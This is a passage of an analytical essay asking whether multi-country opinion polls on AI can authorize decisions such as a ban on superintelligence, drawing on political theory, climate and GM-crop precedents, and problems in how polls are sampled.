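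A few months later, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published its *Peoples' Climate Vote 2024*. For the survey, it worked with the University of Oxford and the survey company GeoPoll to put 15 questions to more than 73,000 people in 77 countries, which together have 87% of the world's population. Of the respondents, 80% wanted stronger climate action from their governments, 86% wanted countries to set aside their differences and cooperate on it, and 72% wanted a quick move away from fossil fuels.

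These climate results come much closer to a mandate than anything pollsters have found about AI. The majorities are larger, they come from both poor and rich countries, and two teams found them independently. Andre and colleagues' question also names governments as the ones who should act, although "do more" could mean anything from planting trees to closing every coal mine.

UNDP called its survey a vote, and its head, Achim Steiner, urged leaders to take note of it as they prepared their next national pledges under the Paris climate agreement. Andre and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap between the share of people willing to contribute (69%) and the share respondents thought were willing (43%). People may hold back because they wrongly believe that others won't contribute, so publicizing the true figure could encourage action, whether or not the poll gives anyone authority.

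Governments did not act as if they had received an instruction. The climate news site Carbon Brief counted only 13 of 195 parties that submitted new climate pledges by the deadline of February 10, 2025. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached record highs in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. Supporters of the mandate view therefore cannot assume that politicians will feel bound even by majorities of 80 or 89%. The polls may still have had some effect, since governments might have done even less without them, and the public may have given a mandate that governments ignored.

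The United States is a harder case for this view. In UNDP's survey, 66% of Americans wanted stronger climate action. About five months after its publication, American voters elected Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the Paris agreement and ordered the withdrawal on his first day in office. Many of those voters may have wanted climate action but cared more about prices or immigration. Voters have to choose among good causes that they could support separately in a poll. Both results reflected what Americans wanted, but only the election gave someone the power to decide.

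A campaigner could answer that holding back superintelligence is easier than cutting emissions, since most people would not have to give up anything they already have. That may be right, and it might make support for a prohibition firmer than support for climate action. But the main AI polls have not tested this by including a personal sacrifice in their questions about slowing down, as Andre and colleagues did when they asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change.

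## The view that no poll can authorize a decision

Pollsters could improve the AI surveys by interviewing more people in more countries and asking about specific laws, but supporters of the second view think that even a flawless survey would not change anyone's authority. They see an answer to a pollster as evidence of what someone wants, and an authorization as an act that changes what someone else is allowed to do.

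### Information and authority

In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1988) criticized the mandates that American presidents claim after winning elections. On election night in 1980, the incoming vice president announced that Ronald Reagan's victory, with 50.9% of the vote, was a mandate for peace, prosperity and hope, among other things.

In Dahl's account, an election certainly gives the winner constitutional and legal authority and shows which candidate the most voters preferred. A president who claims a mandate adds that a majority chose the winner because of the winner's policies, and concludes that Congress should give way. The claim about voters' reasons is often false. Dahl cites another political scientist, Stanley Kelley, who studied surveys from the landslides of 1964 and 1972. Some of the winners' policies were popular,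 but no more than 21% of respondents gave any one of them as a reason for liking Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties.

Kelley thought that surveys could save the idea of a mandate, since voters would choose the president and surveys would show why. Dahl agreed that this might work in principle but doubted that it would help presidents much, because they claim their mandates long before anyone has analyzed the data. Kelley's own book on the elections of 1964, 1972 and 1980, for example, came out in 1983. Even in Kelley's version, the survey supplies only information, and the authority comes from an election, which a poll about AI lacks. Dahl thought this authority amounted to a right to try to get policies adopted by constitutional means.

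Dahl, who published a later version of the argument in 1990 as *Myth of the Presidential Mandate*, did not go as far as the second view. He argued only that elections rarely make constituents' wishes clear, and set aside Edmund Burke's argument that legislators should use their own judgment even when they know those wishes. A good poll can make constituents' wishes much clearer, so someone could accept Dahl's argument and still think leaders should obey polls.

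The second view therefore needs an account of what authorization is. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave one in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she treated authorization as the way a representative obtains a position, separate from how well the representative then behaves. The idea goes back to the seventeenth century and Thomas Hobbes, who held that people who authorize others give them the right to act and must accept responsibility for what those others do. Pitkin thought this covered only part of representation, because it left out, among other things, the ability to hold a representative to account.

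Pitkin also described representation by resemblance, and a good sample does represent a population in that way. *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 2* (2013), an essay about choosing officials by lot, calls this "statistical representation", because the sample resembles the population only as a whole. But this resemblance gives nobody a right to act on the population's behalf.

### What an answer to a pollster lacks

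A person who signs a power of attorney names an agent and lists what the agent may do. The law determines in advance what effect the signature will have. The signer can revoke the document and sue an agent who abuses it.

Suppose the same person tells a pollster that they are confident in technology companies to oversee AI, as 74% of respondents did in Google's survey. No rule gives this answer any effect. The answer doesn't specify a company, and the respondent may have been thinking of a local firm rather than Google. Respondents who later change their minds have nobody to notify, and the published figure stays the same. If a company cites the figure and then causes a disaster, the respondents cannot dismiss its directors. A government that cited a poll in favor of a pause would have the same problems, except that its own voters could remove it.

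The most serious problem is that a poll has no rule for acting on the answers, so neither the respondent nor anyone else can tell whether an answer is an opinion or a decision. Someone who wants to annoy the technology industry may tell a pollster that they want AI stopped, but vote differently if their answer would close the office where they work.

The right to withdraw consent has limits even when the consent is valid. A patient can refuse an operation until the surgeon begins, but cannot undo it afterward. Withdrawing consent to superintelligence would matter a great deal before its release and might be impossible after it, which is a reason to demand a clearer act of consent at the start.

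Treating percentages as authority also creates a practical problem by giving organizations a reason to shape public opinion. Nisbet (1975), in *Public Opinion Versus Popular Opinion*, called it a heresy to think that a government's legitimacy rises and falls with its support in the polls. He thought this belief encouraged government agencies to produce propaganda to influence the opinion they were courting. AI companies and campaign groups would have the same incentive. Politicians also try to shape opinion before elections, but the sponsor of a private poll can often choose the day that suits it and keep an unfavorable result secret, which politicians cannot do with an election.

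### Isolated opinions and imposed questions

Two sociologists raised a more basic doubt about whether polls measure public opinion at all. In a 1948 paper reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), Herbert Blumer argued that society consists of organized groups, such as companies, unions and farmers' associations, with very different amounts of power. In his view, public opinion forms as these groups argue with one another, and it affects a decision only when it reaches decision-makers through letters, lobbies and meetings.

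A pollster interviews separate individuals and counts them equally. Blumer complained that nobody could tell from the results whether a respondent was an archbishop or an itinerant laborer, or whether respondents would act on their opinions. A minister who reads that half the country wants AI slowed does not know whether those people belong to any organization or will remember their answer at the next election.

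This is a good reason not to forecast politics from polls alone, but a much weaker reason to think that polls lack authority. An archbishop has more influence than a laborer but no greater right to decide. George Gallup wanted polls partly because lobbies already had too much influence. Blumer anticipated this reply. He said it amounted to proposing a change in how public opinion works, which he found dubious because so many people would be indifferent to the question. Still, he allowed that a referendum by poll might serve as a "corrective supplement". He also accepted that voters count equally in an election. If equal counting deprived polls of authority, it would do the same to elections.

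In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), Pierre Bourdieu was more concerned with who chooses the questions. He argued that pollsters assume everyone can have an opinion, all opinions carry equal weight, and people agree on which questions are worth asking. He and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education. They found more than 200 from the years after the student revolt of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters had often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether teachers should teach differently. Bourdieu concluded that the questions reflected the political worries of people in power, who could then use the answers to justify what they wanted to do.

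Bourdieu also objected to newspapers leaving out people who give no answer. In his example, 20% of respondents support a government, 50% oppose it and 30% do not reply. An editor who drops the 30% can report that 71% oppose the government (50 ÷ 70). He found that women were less likely than men to answer political questions, so the editor would also drop more women than men.

Pollsters impose questions about AI in the same way. When Pew asks whether AI in daily life makes people excited or concerned, a Brazilian who mainly cares about who will own AI can only choose one of the answers offered. Commentators then report that answer as part of what the public thinks.

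Bourdieu made the same complaint about elections. He thought that elections reduce to one question what a pollster would need 200 questions to find out, while candidates blur their differences to attract undecided voters. Anyone who uses his argument to reject polls therefore has to explain why it doesn't also rule out elections. One explanation is that voters who dislike the agenda can, at least in a free country, campaign, start a party or stand for office, whereas a respondent cannot add a question to Pew's questionnaire.

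### Elections and selection by lot

Defenders of polls can point out that ordinary politics treats people less equally than a good sample does. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996) that surveys are like elections in which everyone has an equal voice, but they get better turnout, collect more information and continue between elections.

Verba's evidence came from a large study of political activity in the United States. About 90% of people with an advanced education and a professional job planned meetings and gave presentations, skills that help people influence politicians, compared with about 5% of people with a high school education and a lower-status job. Families on welfare were more than twice as likely as recipients of Social Security, the public pension system, to have had serious trouble meeting basic needs. Yet Social Security recipients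 were three times as likely to have been politically active about their program. A minister who listened only to Blumer's organized groups would hear little from families on welfare, but a pollster could reach them.

Verba's point about turnout is weaker now than when he made it. In the academic surveys he mentioned, 25 to 30% of people refused to take part. The response rate of Pew's American panel, counted from the first invitation, is now 3%. Verba also acknowledged that polls cost money and that whoever pays for them chooses the subject. He said he was not recommending government by survey. He valued polls because politicians can learn from them about people who would otherwise stay silent.

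Verba even thought that counting everyone equally could be a fault. Twice as many of his respondents took the most pro-choice position on abortion as took the most pro-life one. But abortion accounted for 58% of the strongly pro-life group's political activity and only 11% of the strongly pro-choice group's. He considered it reasonable for politicians to give extra weight to people who cared that much. A poll on slowing AI gives equal weight to a person who has never thought about the subject and one who gave up a career over it.

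Selection by lot is a closer parallel to polling, because the ancient Athenians gave power to people chosen at random. Bernard Manin's *The principles of representative government* explains why Montesquieu, in the eighteenth century, thought that lot suited democracy and election suited aristocracy. Lot gives every citizen a reasonable chance of holding office, whereas voters tend to choose people who are already prominent. In Venice, the nobles of the Great Council voted freely, but the most powerful offices kept going to the same few people.

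According to Montesquieu, the Athenians chose officials by lot only from among volunteers. Judges examined the people selected, and anyone could accuse them of being unfit. When their term ended, they faced another judgment on their conduct. Pollsters also select people at random, but without the other steps.

Selection by lot weakens one objection to polls, that nobody can represent people who did not choose them. *Representation and Randomness, Part One* (2010), a reply to the philosopher Philip Pettit, denies that representation always requires consent. Juries support this view, since existing law gives their verdicts authority even though the public does not elect jurors. A government could pass a similar law for a citizens' assembly on AI.

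Some theorists have loosened the idea of representation further. Michael Saward's *The representative claim* treats representation as a claim that someone makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrew Rehfeld's theory that a representative is anyone whom the relevant audience accepts as one. On this theory, a campaign group could represent humanity at an AI summit if the delegates accepted it. But the theory also covers undemocratic representatives, so the delegates' acceptance would not show that the group had any right to speak for humanity.

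### A perfect poll

In a hypothetical poll, every adult on Earth is asked whether governments should ban the development of superintelligence until scientists have shown it to be safe. The wording is fair, everyone fully understands the subject and answers honestly, and 70% say yes. Nobody could object that the pollster missed people, misled them or caught them uninformed.

The result would matter a great deal, but it would not give anyone new powers. A government that ignored it would owe its people reasons, and Pitkin thought that people should judge their representatives by such reasons. No company could claim that humanity had agreed to its plans. A parliament that could already ban superintelligence would have a much better reason to do so, but a president who sent police to close a laboratory in another country would still break the same laws.

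Suppose the question also asks whether a specific body, such as a new international agency, should have the power to close laboratories. It is then clear what a "yes" supports, but saying that the agency should have this power does not give it the power. In the same way, a town keeps its old mayor even if 70% of residents tell a pollster that Maria should be mayor.

A pollster might announce in advance that the result will be binding. Some people would then answer more carefully, because they would think they were making a decision. But the pollster has no power to make the result binding, just as a passenger who organizes a show of hands on whether a train should skip the next station does not gain control of the train.

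Suppose governments adopt the rule instead, agreeing by treaty before anyone answers that the agency will get its power if two-thirds of adults say yes. The same 70% would then create authority, and the poll would be a referendum. If the treaty had set the threshold at three-quarters, the same answers would have created none. The answers create authority under the treaty because people with the right to decide their effect adopted a rule beforehand.

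The treaty could also provide for a second vote after five years and a court that can dismiss the agency's director. The first vote would already have given the agency its authority. These provisions would let people take that authority back, and would make it much more sensible to grant it.

Using a sample instead of all adults changes little. Suppose the treaty says that 1,000 randomly selected adults will decide, again by two-thirds. If 70% of all adults favor the ban, a sample will fall short of the threshold only about one time in 100. The agency's authority would then come from a poll, much as a verdict's authority comes from 12 jurors. A poll could therefore authorize a decision, but only if a rule gave it that effect, and none of the main multi-country polls on AI had such a rule.

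A supporter of the mandate view might object that this gives existing governments a veto over the people, who are supposed to be the source of those governments' authority. American history offers some support for the objection. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, any change needed the approval of every state legislature. In 1787 the framers ignored this rule and declared that conventions in nine of the 13 states would be enough to establish the new Constitution. Few people today think the new government lacked authority because of it.

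Even so, the framers published the nine-state rule before the conventions voted, and the delegates knew that a "yes" would help create a government. The example suggests that a people can authorize something without its rulers' permission, but not that they can do so without knowing it, as respondents to an ordinary poll would have to. The nine states also bound only themselves, so North Carolina and Rhode Island could stay out at first, whereas nobody could stay out of a decision to build superintelligence.

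### Risks that a majority may not impose

Suppose instead that in a binding world referendum, 70% of adults vote to let a company build a superintelligence that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Well over a billion adults would have voted against it, and some two billion children would have had no vote. Many people would say the majority had no right to risk the others' lives, just as 70% of a town could not authorize a company to test a dangerous drug in the water supply.

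This view cannot forbid every risk that someone has not agreed to, because that would rule out driving. But the risk from traffic is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and courts can compensate victims or their families. A 5% chance that superintelligence kills all eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and nobody would be left to compensate. If the chance were one in a billion, expected deaths would be eight, and the comparison with traffic would be fair. Whether the view is right therefore depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence is, which people cannot settle by voting.

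The limit applies to parliaments and referendums as much as to polls. It is a stronger objection to building superintelligence than to waiting, even counting the people for whom a delayed cure would come too late.

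## The view that polls show where authority would be contested

Someone who thinks an ordinary poll cannot authorize anything may still want a government to read the polls before it acts. If 80% of a town's drivers tell a pollster they will refuse to pay a new parking charge, the council can still legally impose it, but should expect many drivers not to pay. On this view, polls about AI are evidence of who would accept a decision, who would resist it, and whose authority the resisters would dispute.

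On this view, polls that show widespread opposition can also defeat a claim to act with the public's consent, though widespread support is not enough to establish one.

### Why opposition counts for more than support

Suppose a surgeon claims that a patient has consented to an operation. If the patient tells a nurse, "I don't want it," the claim is seriously in doubt, because consent requires willingness. But consent has other requirements too, so if the patient tells the nurse that the operation sounds like a good idea, the surgeon still has to explain the risks and ask for permission.

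This rule applies to anyone who claims public consent, including campaigners who want to stop AI. It may seem to favor those campaigners by letting polls count only when they show opposition, but if 70% of people opposed a pause in AI development, a campaigner could not claim public consent for one. The rule does not affect a company that claims only to be obeying the law, however unpopular the company is, because the company never claimed consent.

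A harder objection comes from probability. If one result of a poll would count against a claim, the opposite result must count for it, at least a little. Suppose a mining company says that a village agreed to its mine at a meeting no outsider attended, and a judge gives this a 10% chance of being true. The judge orders a survey and thinks it equally likely to find most villagers opposed or most in favor. If opposition would lower the chance to 1%, support must raise it to some figure x, and the two must average out to the judge's starting point:

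0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × x = 10%, so x = 19%

A favorable survey would nearly double the chance that the company is being truthful, but the judge still shouldn't rule for the company. Favorable polls are therefore evidence, but much weaker evidence than unfavorable ones. With AI, they aren't even weak evidence of an agreement, because nobody claims that the world's people met and agreed to anything. They can still show that people are willing.

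Defenders of this view must also apply the same standards to findings of support and opposition. If they dismiss a finding of 60% support because the question was confusing, they must also dismiss a finding of 60% opposition when the question was just as confusing.

The more people a government claims to act for, the less opposition it takes to prove the claim wrong. If it claims to act for everyone, an objection from a single large country makes the claim false, but a claim to act for most people could still be true.

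Public opposition does not defeat every kind of authority. A court may have every right to protect an unpopular religious minority even if most of the country disagrees, because its authority comes from a constitution and does not depend on the majority's consent.

### Legitimacy without a world electorate

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane asked what could give authority to international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They argued that such a body does not need a worldwide democracy behind it, since none is likely to exist soon. They also thought the agreement of states was not enough, because many governments do not represent their people.

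Under their standard, democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights, must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and must broadly do what it was set up to do. It should also give outsiders enough information to judge and challenge it.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy doesn't include popularity. An AI agency could meet the standard and still be unpopular, or be popular after years of lying about its work. But they also thought that international institutions would thrive only if democratic publics saw them as legitimate. Voters can elect a government that withdraws from the agency, which ends that state's continuing consent. A poll could give the agency early warning of this, even though it doesn't determine whether the agency is legitimate.

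European integration shows how such a warning can go unnoticed. In *Europe's Would-Be Polity* (1970), Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold described a "permissive consensus" in which most people in the European Community vaguely favored integration but paid little attention to it, so leaders could make treaties with little interference. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that a "constraining dissensus" had replaced it. From the early 1990s, parties and referendums made integration an issue in domestic politics, and leaders negotiating in Brussels had to worry about voters at home. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it a year later, after Denmark won several exemptions.

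The proposed European constitution is the clearest case of support in polls that did not carry over to a vote. In late 2004, around seven in ten people in France and the Netherlands told Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey, that they favored a constitution for the European Union (EU). The following spring, 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected the actual text. Many people liked the idea of a constitution but disliked this one or the government proposing it. The two votes changed how European leaders pursued integration more than they changed the result, because leaders then put much of the text into another treaty, which nearly every country ratified without a referendum.

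Public opinion on AI in much of continental Europe looks like the older, permissive kind. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports that between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. A government that took these responses as permission could be making the same mistake as the drafters of the constitution.

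### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew's questions about regulators are the best evidence so far of where people would distrust each power if it tried to set global AI rules. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted several governments to regulate AI effectively. In 2026 it asked about China, the United States and the EU in a smaller group of countries, and The News International gives medians for the seven middle-income ones.

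| Regulator | Trust, 2025 (25 countries) | Do not trust, 2025 | Trust, 2026 (seven middle-income countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | not reported |
| EU | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) presented the newer result as a Chinese victory. The Chinese state broadcaster's summary mentions 12 countries and regions but not that Pew's survey covered 37 countries. China did lead in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. However, its overall lead was small, and a median of 43% across seven countries means that in at least four of them no more than 43% of people trusted China.

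The table compares different sets of countries, so it doesn't show that trust in China rose from 27% to 43% or that trust in the EU collapsed. The 2025 list included Japan, where 7% trusted China to regulate AI, and the United States, where 13% did. Even in 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. Some of the change is probably real, though. Pew's Moira Fagan said that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries, and Pew Research Center found in 2026 that China was viewed favorably by more people than the United States was in most of 36 countries.

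No power has a strong claim to act for everyone. The United States would face distrust in most of Europe, and Americans are split almost evenly, with 44% trusting their country to regulate AI and 47% not. The EU did best in 2025. Its support extended beyond its members, with majorities trusting it in Nigeria, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya and Canada, but only about a third or fewer trusted it in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development, and found that people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least.

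People trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust foreign ones, but the level of trust varies widely between countries. Poushter, Corichi and Fagan (2025) found that 89% of Indians trusted India to regulate AI, far above the median of 55% across countries. In the median country, about a third of people did not trust their own government to do it well.

Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* concluded from the 2025 results that many people trust neither the United States nor China. The medians alone give little support to this. In a country where 48% distrusted one and 60% distrusted the other, the share who distrusted both could be as low as 8% (48 + 60 − 100). Many of those who distrust the United States may be the same people who trust China. A country split this way might resist either power, with different people protesting each time.

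Distrust also doesn't show what people would resist. Someone who thinks the United States regulates AI badly because it is too lenient with its companies might welcome an American order to shut down a dangerous system, and object only if the United States did nothing. Someone else may fear that American rules would keep poorer countries from building their own AI, and would object to the same order. Pew's question counts both people as distrusting the United States.

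The answers may have more to do with foreign policy than with AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Asia Times reports a similar divide over whether the United States and China are reliable partners. In the Philippines, 81% considered the United States reliable and 42% considered China reliable, while in Pakistan the figures were 36% for the United States and 84% for China. If trust in a country to regulate AI depends on its general reputation, an unpopular war or a new president could change that trust before any AI treaty took effect.

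Trust in a country's AI products is a separate matter. Chen reports that in Public First's 15-country poll, which did not include China, trust minus distrust was +22 for Japanese AI models, +16 for American ones and −8 for Chinese ones. These net scores don't show how strongly people feel. According to The Next Web, Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust, so a plan to rely on them would probably have determined supporters and opponents.

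### Genetically modified crops in Europe

People who tell a pollster that they oppose something often do nothing about it. Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops is a useful test of whether polls can predict resistance, because Eurobarometer surveys measured opinion of the technology before governments blocked it.

In October and November 1996, Eurobarometer interviewed about 16,000 people in the 15 countries then in the EU. On average, they thought insect-resistant GM crops were useful and leaned slightly toward encouraging them. They were less keen on GM food. A seed company that read only these answers could reasonably have expected Europe to accept its crops.

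Other answers in the same survey were more worrying for the industry. About three-quarters of respondents wanted labels on GM food, and six in ten wanted the public to have a say in new developments. *Europe Ambivalent on Biotechnology* (1997), which analyzed the survey, found that people would tolerate some risk from a useful product but tended to oppose applications they thought morally wrong, however useful they were.

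That same autumn, American soybeans arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, which made labeling very difficult. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize that only France, among the 15 governments, had supported. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks. In April about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. Protesters in several countries destroyed trial crops, and British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands in 1998.

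The Commission approved no GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Ministers needed 62 of 87 votes to approve a crop, and these five governments held 30, so the other ten could not approve one on their own. The Commission could still have forced approvals through, as it had with the maize, but it chose not to.

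The polls predicted some of this. Austrians were among the most hostile to GM food in 1996, and their government was among the first to act. Spaniards were more favorable, and Spanish farmers kept planting GM maize throughout the halt. France fits this pattern less well, because its government supported the maize in 1996 and joined the blockade three years later.

Eurobarometer asked again in November 1999 and found that support for GM food had fallen in most of the EU. By then the halt was a year old, so the protests and bans may have been a cause of the fall as well as a result of public opposition. Mad cow disease is another likely cause. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring them that it was safe. Europeans had good reason to doubt officials who told them that a new food was harmless,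 and pollsters who asked only about GM crops would not have detected that distrust.

Shoppers did surprisingly little to resist GM food. From 1996 to 1999, two British supermarket chains sold well over a million cans of tomato puree that was clearly labeled as GM and cheaper than the ordinary kind. In *Do European Consumers Buy GM Foods?* (2008), Vivian Moses and colleagues found that what people said about GM food was a poor guide to what they bought. Most of the resistance came from campaigners, supermarkets and governments. A supermarket could drop GM ingredients at little cost, and risked losing customers if a rival dropped them first.

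Overwhelming opposition in polls can also fail to stop a policy. In February 2003, Spain's official polling institute found that 91% of Spaniards opposed a war in Iraq, and enormous crowds marched against it. The government supported the invasion anyway. It lost the election a year later, three days after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid, and the new government withdrew Spain's troops. Opponents of the war had no way to stop it in 2003, whereas five governments could stop GM crops with their votes.

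Opposition to AI will probably become effective resistance only where people have similar opportunities. A town can refuse permission for a data center, and a government can keep a foreign AI product out of its market. People in a country without data centers or much purchasing power may be just as angry but have much less effect. A poll that counts only how many people object does not measure this difference.

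### How much people care

Opposition is also more likely to lead to action when people care about the subject. In Public First's poll, according to GZERO Media, slightly more than a third of respondents put AI among the issues that would worry them most over the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

That is a high figure for a subject that few voters had thought about five years earlier. But a third of respondents naming AI is weaker evidence of coming resistance than a fifth of Austria's electorate signing the 1997 petition, because signers had to go to a local government office. Respondents who name AI may also have jobs in mind, and might join a strike against layoffs without objecting to a treaty that allows superintelligence.

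A third of people is enough for a serious movement, even if only some of them act. Lippert opens Pew's 2026 report with a photograph of demonstrators outside OpenAI's London offices. A small, determined group can matter more than a large, indifferent majority, particularly if the majority doesn't mind the group winning. People's priorities can also change quickly after an accident, as they did over mad cow disease, so low concern today doesn't guarantee that people will accept a decision in five years' time.

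### Evidence that AI polls predict resistance

Nobody has yet shown that multi-country polls on AI predict resistance. Researchers could test whether they do when a single decision affects many countries at about the same time, such as a treaty or the release of a powerful new system. They would need to ask people beforehand whether they opposed the decision and what they would do about it. They would also have to define resistance in advance, for example as petitions, strikes, court cases or a government's refusal to comply, because otherwise they could find some form of it almost anywhere.

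The poll would then have to predict resistance better than simpler measures do. The French protest often and about many things, so a correct forecast of French protests against an AI treaty would be weak evidence of the poll's value. The poll would be useful if countries with more opposition to the treaty resisted it more than expected from their record of protest, their income and their general opinion of the power behind the treaty.

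With so few countries, only a fairly strong relationship could be distinguished from chance. The correlation between stated opposition and later resistance would have to be at least about 0.33 across 37 countries, or about 0.75 across seven, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people again after the decision to see whether those who said they would act did so.

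The same study could test the practical side of the asymmetry, which is whether opposition in polls predicts resistance better than support predicts acceptance. If it does, high opposition should usually be followed by resistance, while high support should often collapse once people see the details, as it did with the European constitution. If support proved just as reliable as opposition, governments trying to predict how people will react would have no reason to trust a favorable poll less than an unfavorable one.

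## Who is missing from the samples

A government can use polls to anticipate resistance only among the kinds of people pollsters reach. The main polls on AI skip entire countries. In the countries they cover, many miss people without internet access or people in areas too dangerous for interviewers. Some respondents may also be afraid to say what they think.

### Missing countries

Pew's 2026 survey included no low-income countries. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 countries from Pew's spring fieldwork, all high- or middle-income. The United States brings the total to 37. Roughly 600 million people live in the countries the World Bank classifies as low-income, which include Chad, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

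China is a bigger omission. About 19% of the world's adults live there, more than in the United States, the European Union and all the low-income countries combined.

| Poll | Low-income countries | China | Share of the world's adults living in the countries surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025 | 0 of 25 | No | 45% |
| Pew 2026 | 0 of 37 | No | 54% |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 0 | In some years | 45% without China, 65% with it |
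| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 0 of 47 | Yes | 65% |
| Politico and Public First | 0 of 6 | No | At most 9% |

The shares are approximate and based on United Nations population estimates for 2025. Public First's larger poll of 15 countries also left out China. GZERO Media ranks nine countries, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam, by their views of AI's effect on society. Together, these nine countries have about a third of the world's adults.

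Low-income countries have about 6% of the world's adults, so including them could move a worldwide percentage by at most six points, while including China could move it by up to 19. But a treaty on AI would also need governments in countries like Chad and Malawi to comply, and they could learn very little about their own citizens' opinions from a worldwide average.

Adding countries also helps less than one might expect. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed answers from 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers, and differences among people in the same country accounted for the rest. Countries can still differ noticeably, since on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a 6% share means that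 country results typically lie about 12 percentage points from the average. But even a poll that covered every country could be wrong if the people sampled within each country were unrepresentative.

### People without internet access

About 2 billion people, a quarter of humanity, are offline, according to the UN agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82% of people in cities are online, compared with 63% in rural areas, and women are somewhat less likely to be online than men.

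Calling people instead would not solve the problem everywhere. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone.

Online panels miss more people than these figures suggest, since most internet users have never joined one. In its 2025 AI Monitor, Ipsos described its samples as "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent than the general population" in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey. It advised readers to treat these results as the views of the better-connected part of each country. In India, Ipsos interviewed most of its respondents face to face, but only in towns and cities.

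These 13 countries have about two-thirds of the adults in all the countries Ipsos surveyed. The countries where Ipsos considers its samples representative have only about 15% of the world's adults, and even there it leaves out people aged 75 and over. Press reports usually give the average across countries without mentioning these limits.

Google's claim that the world has embraced AI has a similar weakness. Ipsos conducted the survey behind it only online, even in India, and people who answer online surveys have already adopted at least some technology.

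### How far missing people could move a result

The effect of leaving people out depends on how many they are and how much they differ from those who were reachable. If c is the share of adults who are online, then:

True share = c × online share + (1 − c) × offline share

Suppose 35% of a country's adults are online and 70% of those online want AI slowed. Online adults who want AI slowed are then 24.5% of all adults (0.35 × 70%). The national figure could be anywhere from 24.5%, if nobody offline wants AI slowed, to 89.5%, if everybody offline does (24.5% + 65%). An online poll alone therefore cannot establish whether most of the country's adults want AI slowed, even if every internet user answers it.

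The economist Charles Manski developed this approach of reporting the full range that missing data allow. The range is often implausibly wide because its endpoints assume that offline people all hold the same opinion, which is very unlikely. If their support for slowing AI is within 20 points of the online figure, national support is between 57% and 83%, a majority in either case. The majority would disappear only if fewer than about 39% of offline people wanted AI slowed. A campaigner who cites an online poll in such a country should have some reason to think that offline support is higher than that.

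Leaving out people who are offline matters much less in a rich country. If 93% of adults are online and 70% of those want AI slowed, the share of all adults who want it slowed must be between 65.1% and 72.1%. The Melbourne survey's results are therefore much more reliable for Denmark than for Nigeria, though it used online panels in both.

Pollsters try to narrow the range by weighting. Suppose that university graduates make up 40% of the people online in the first country but only 16% of all adults, and that 85% of online graduates and 60% of other online adults want AI slowed. The unweighted result is 70%. Once the pollster gives graduates their correct share, it falls to 64%:

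0.16 × 85 + 0.84 × 60 = 64

This weighting improves the estimate if offline people without degrees think like online people without degrees. But if only 30% of the offline group want AI slowed, the true national figure is about 45%. The weighted poll would still report a large majority, and the pollster could not detect the error from the data.

Weighting works best when a pollster knows which characteristics are linked to both being offline and holding different opinions, and has enough online respondents with those characteristics. It works badly for groups in which hardly anyone is online. If older village women are 10% of a population but only five of 1,000 respondents, each of the five has to count 20 times, and one woman's unusual answer can shift the national result by two points.

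Weighting cannot correct for any effect that being offline has on opinion. Pew found greater worry about AI among people who use the internet less. If that pattern extends to people who are never online, online panels understate concern. But many of those people may have no opinion of AI at all, so pollsters should not assume that the pattern extends to them.

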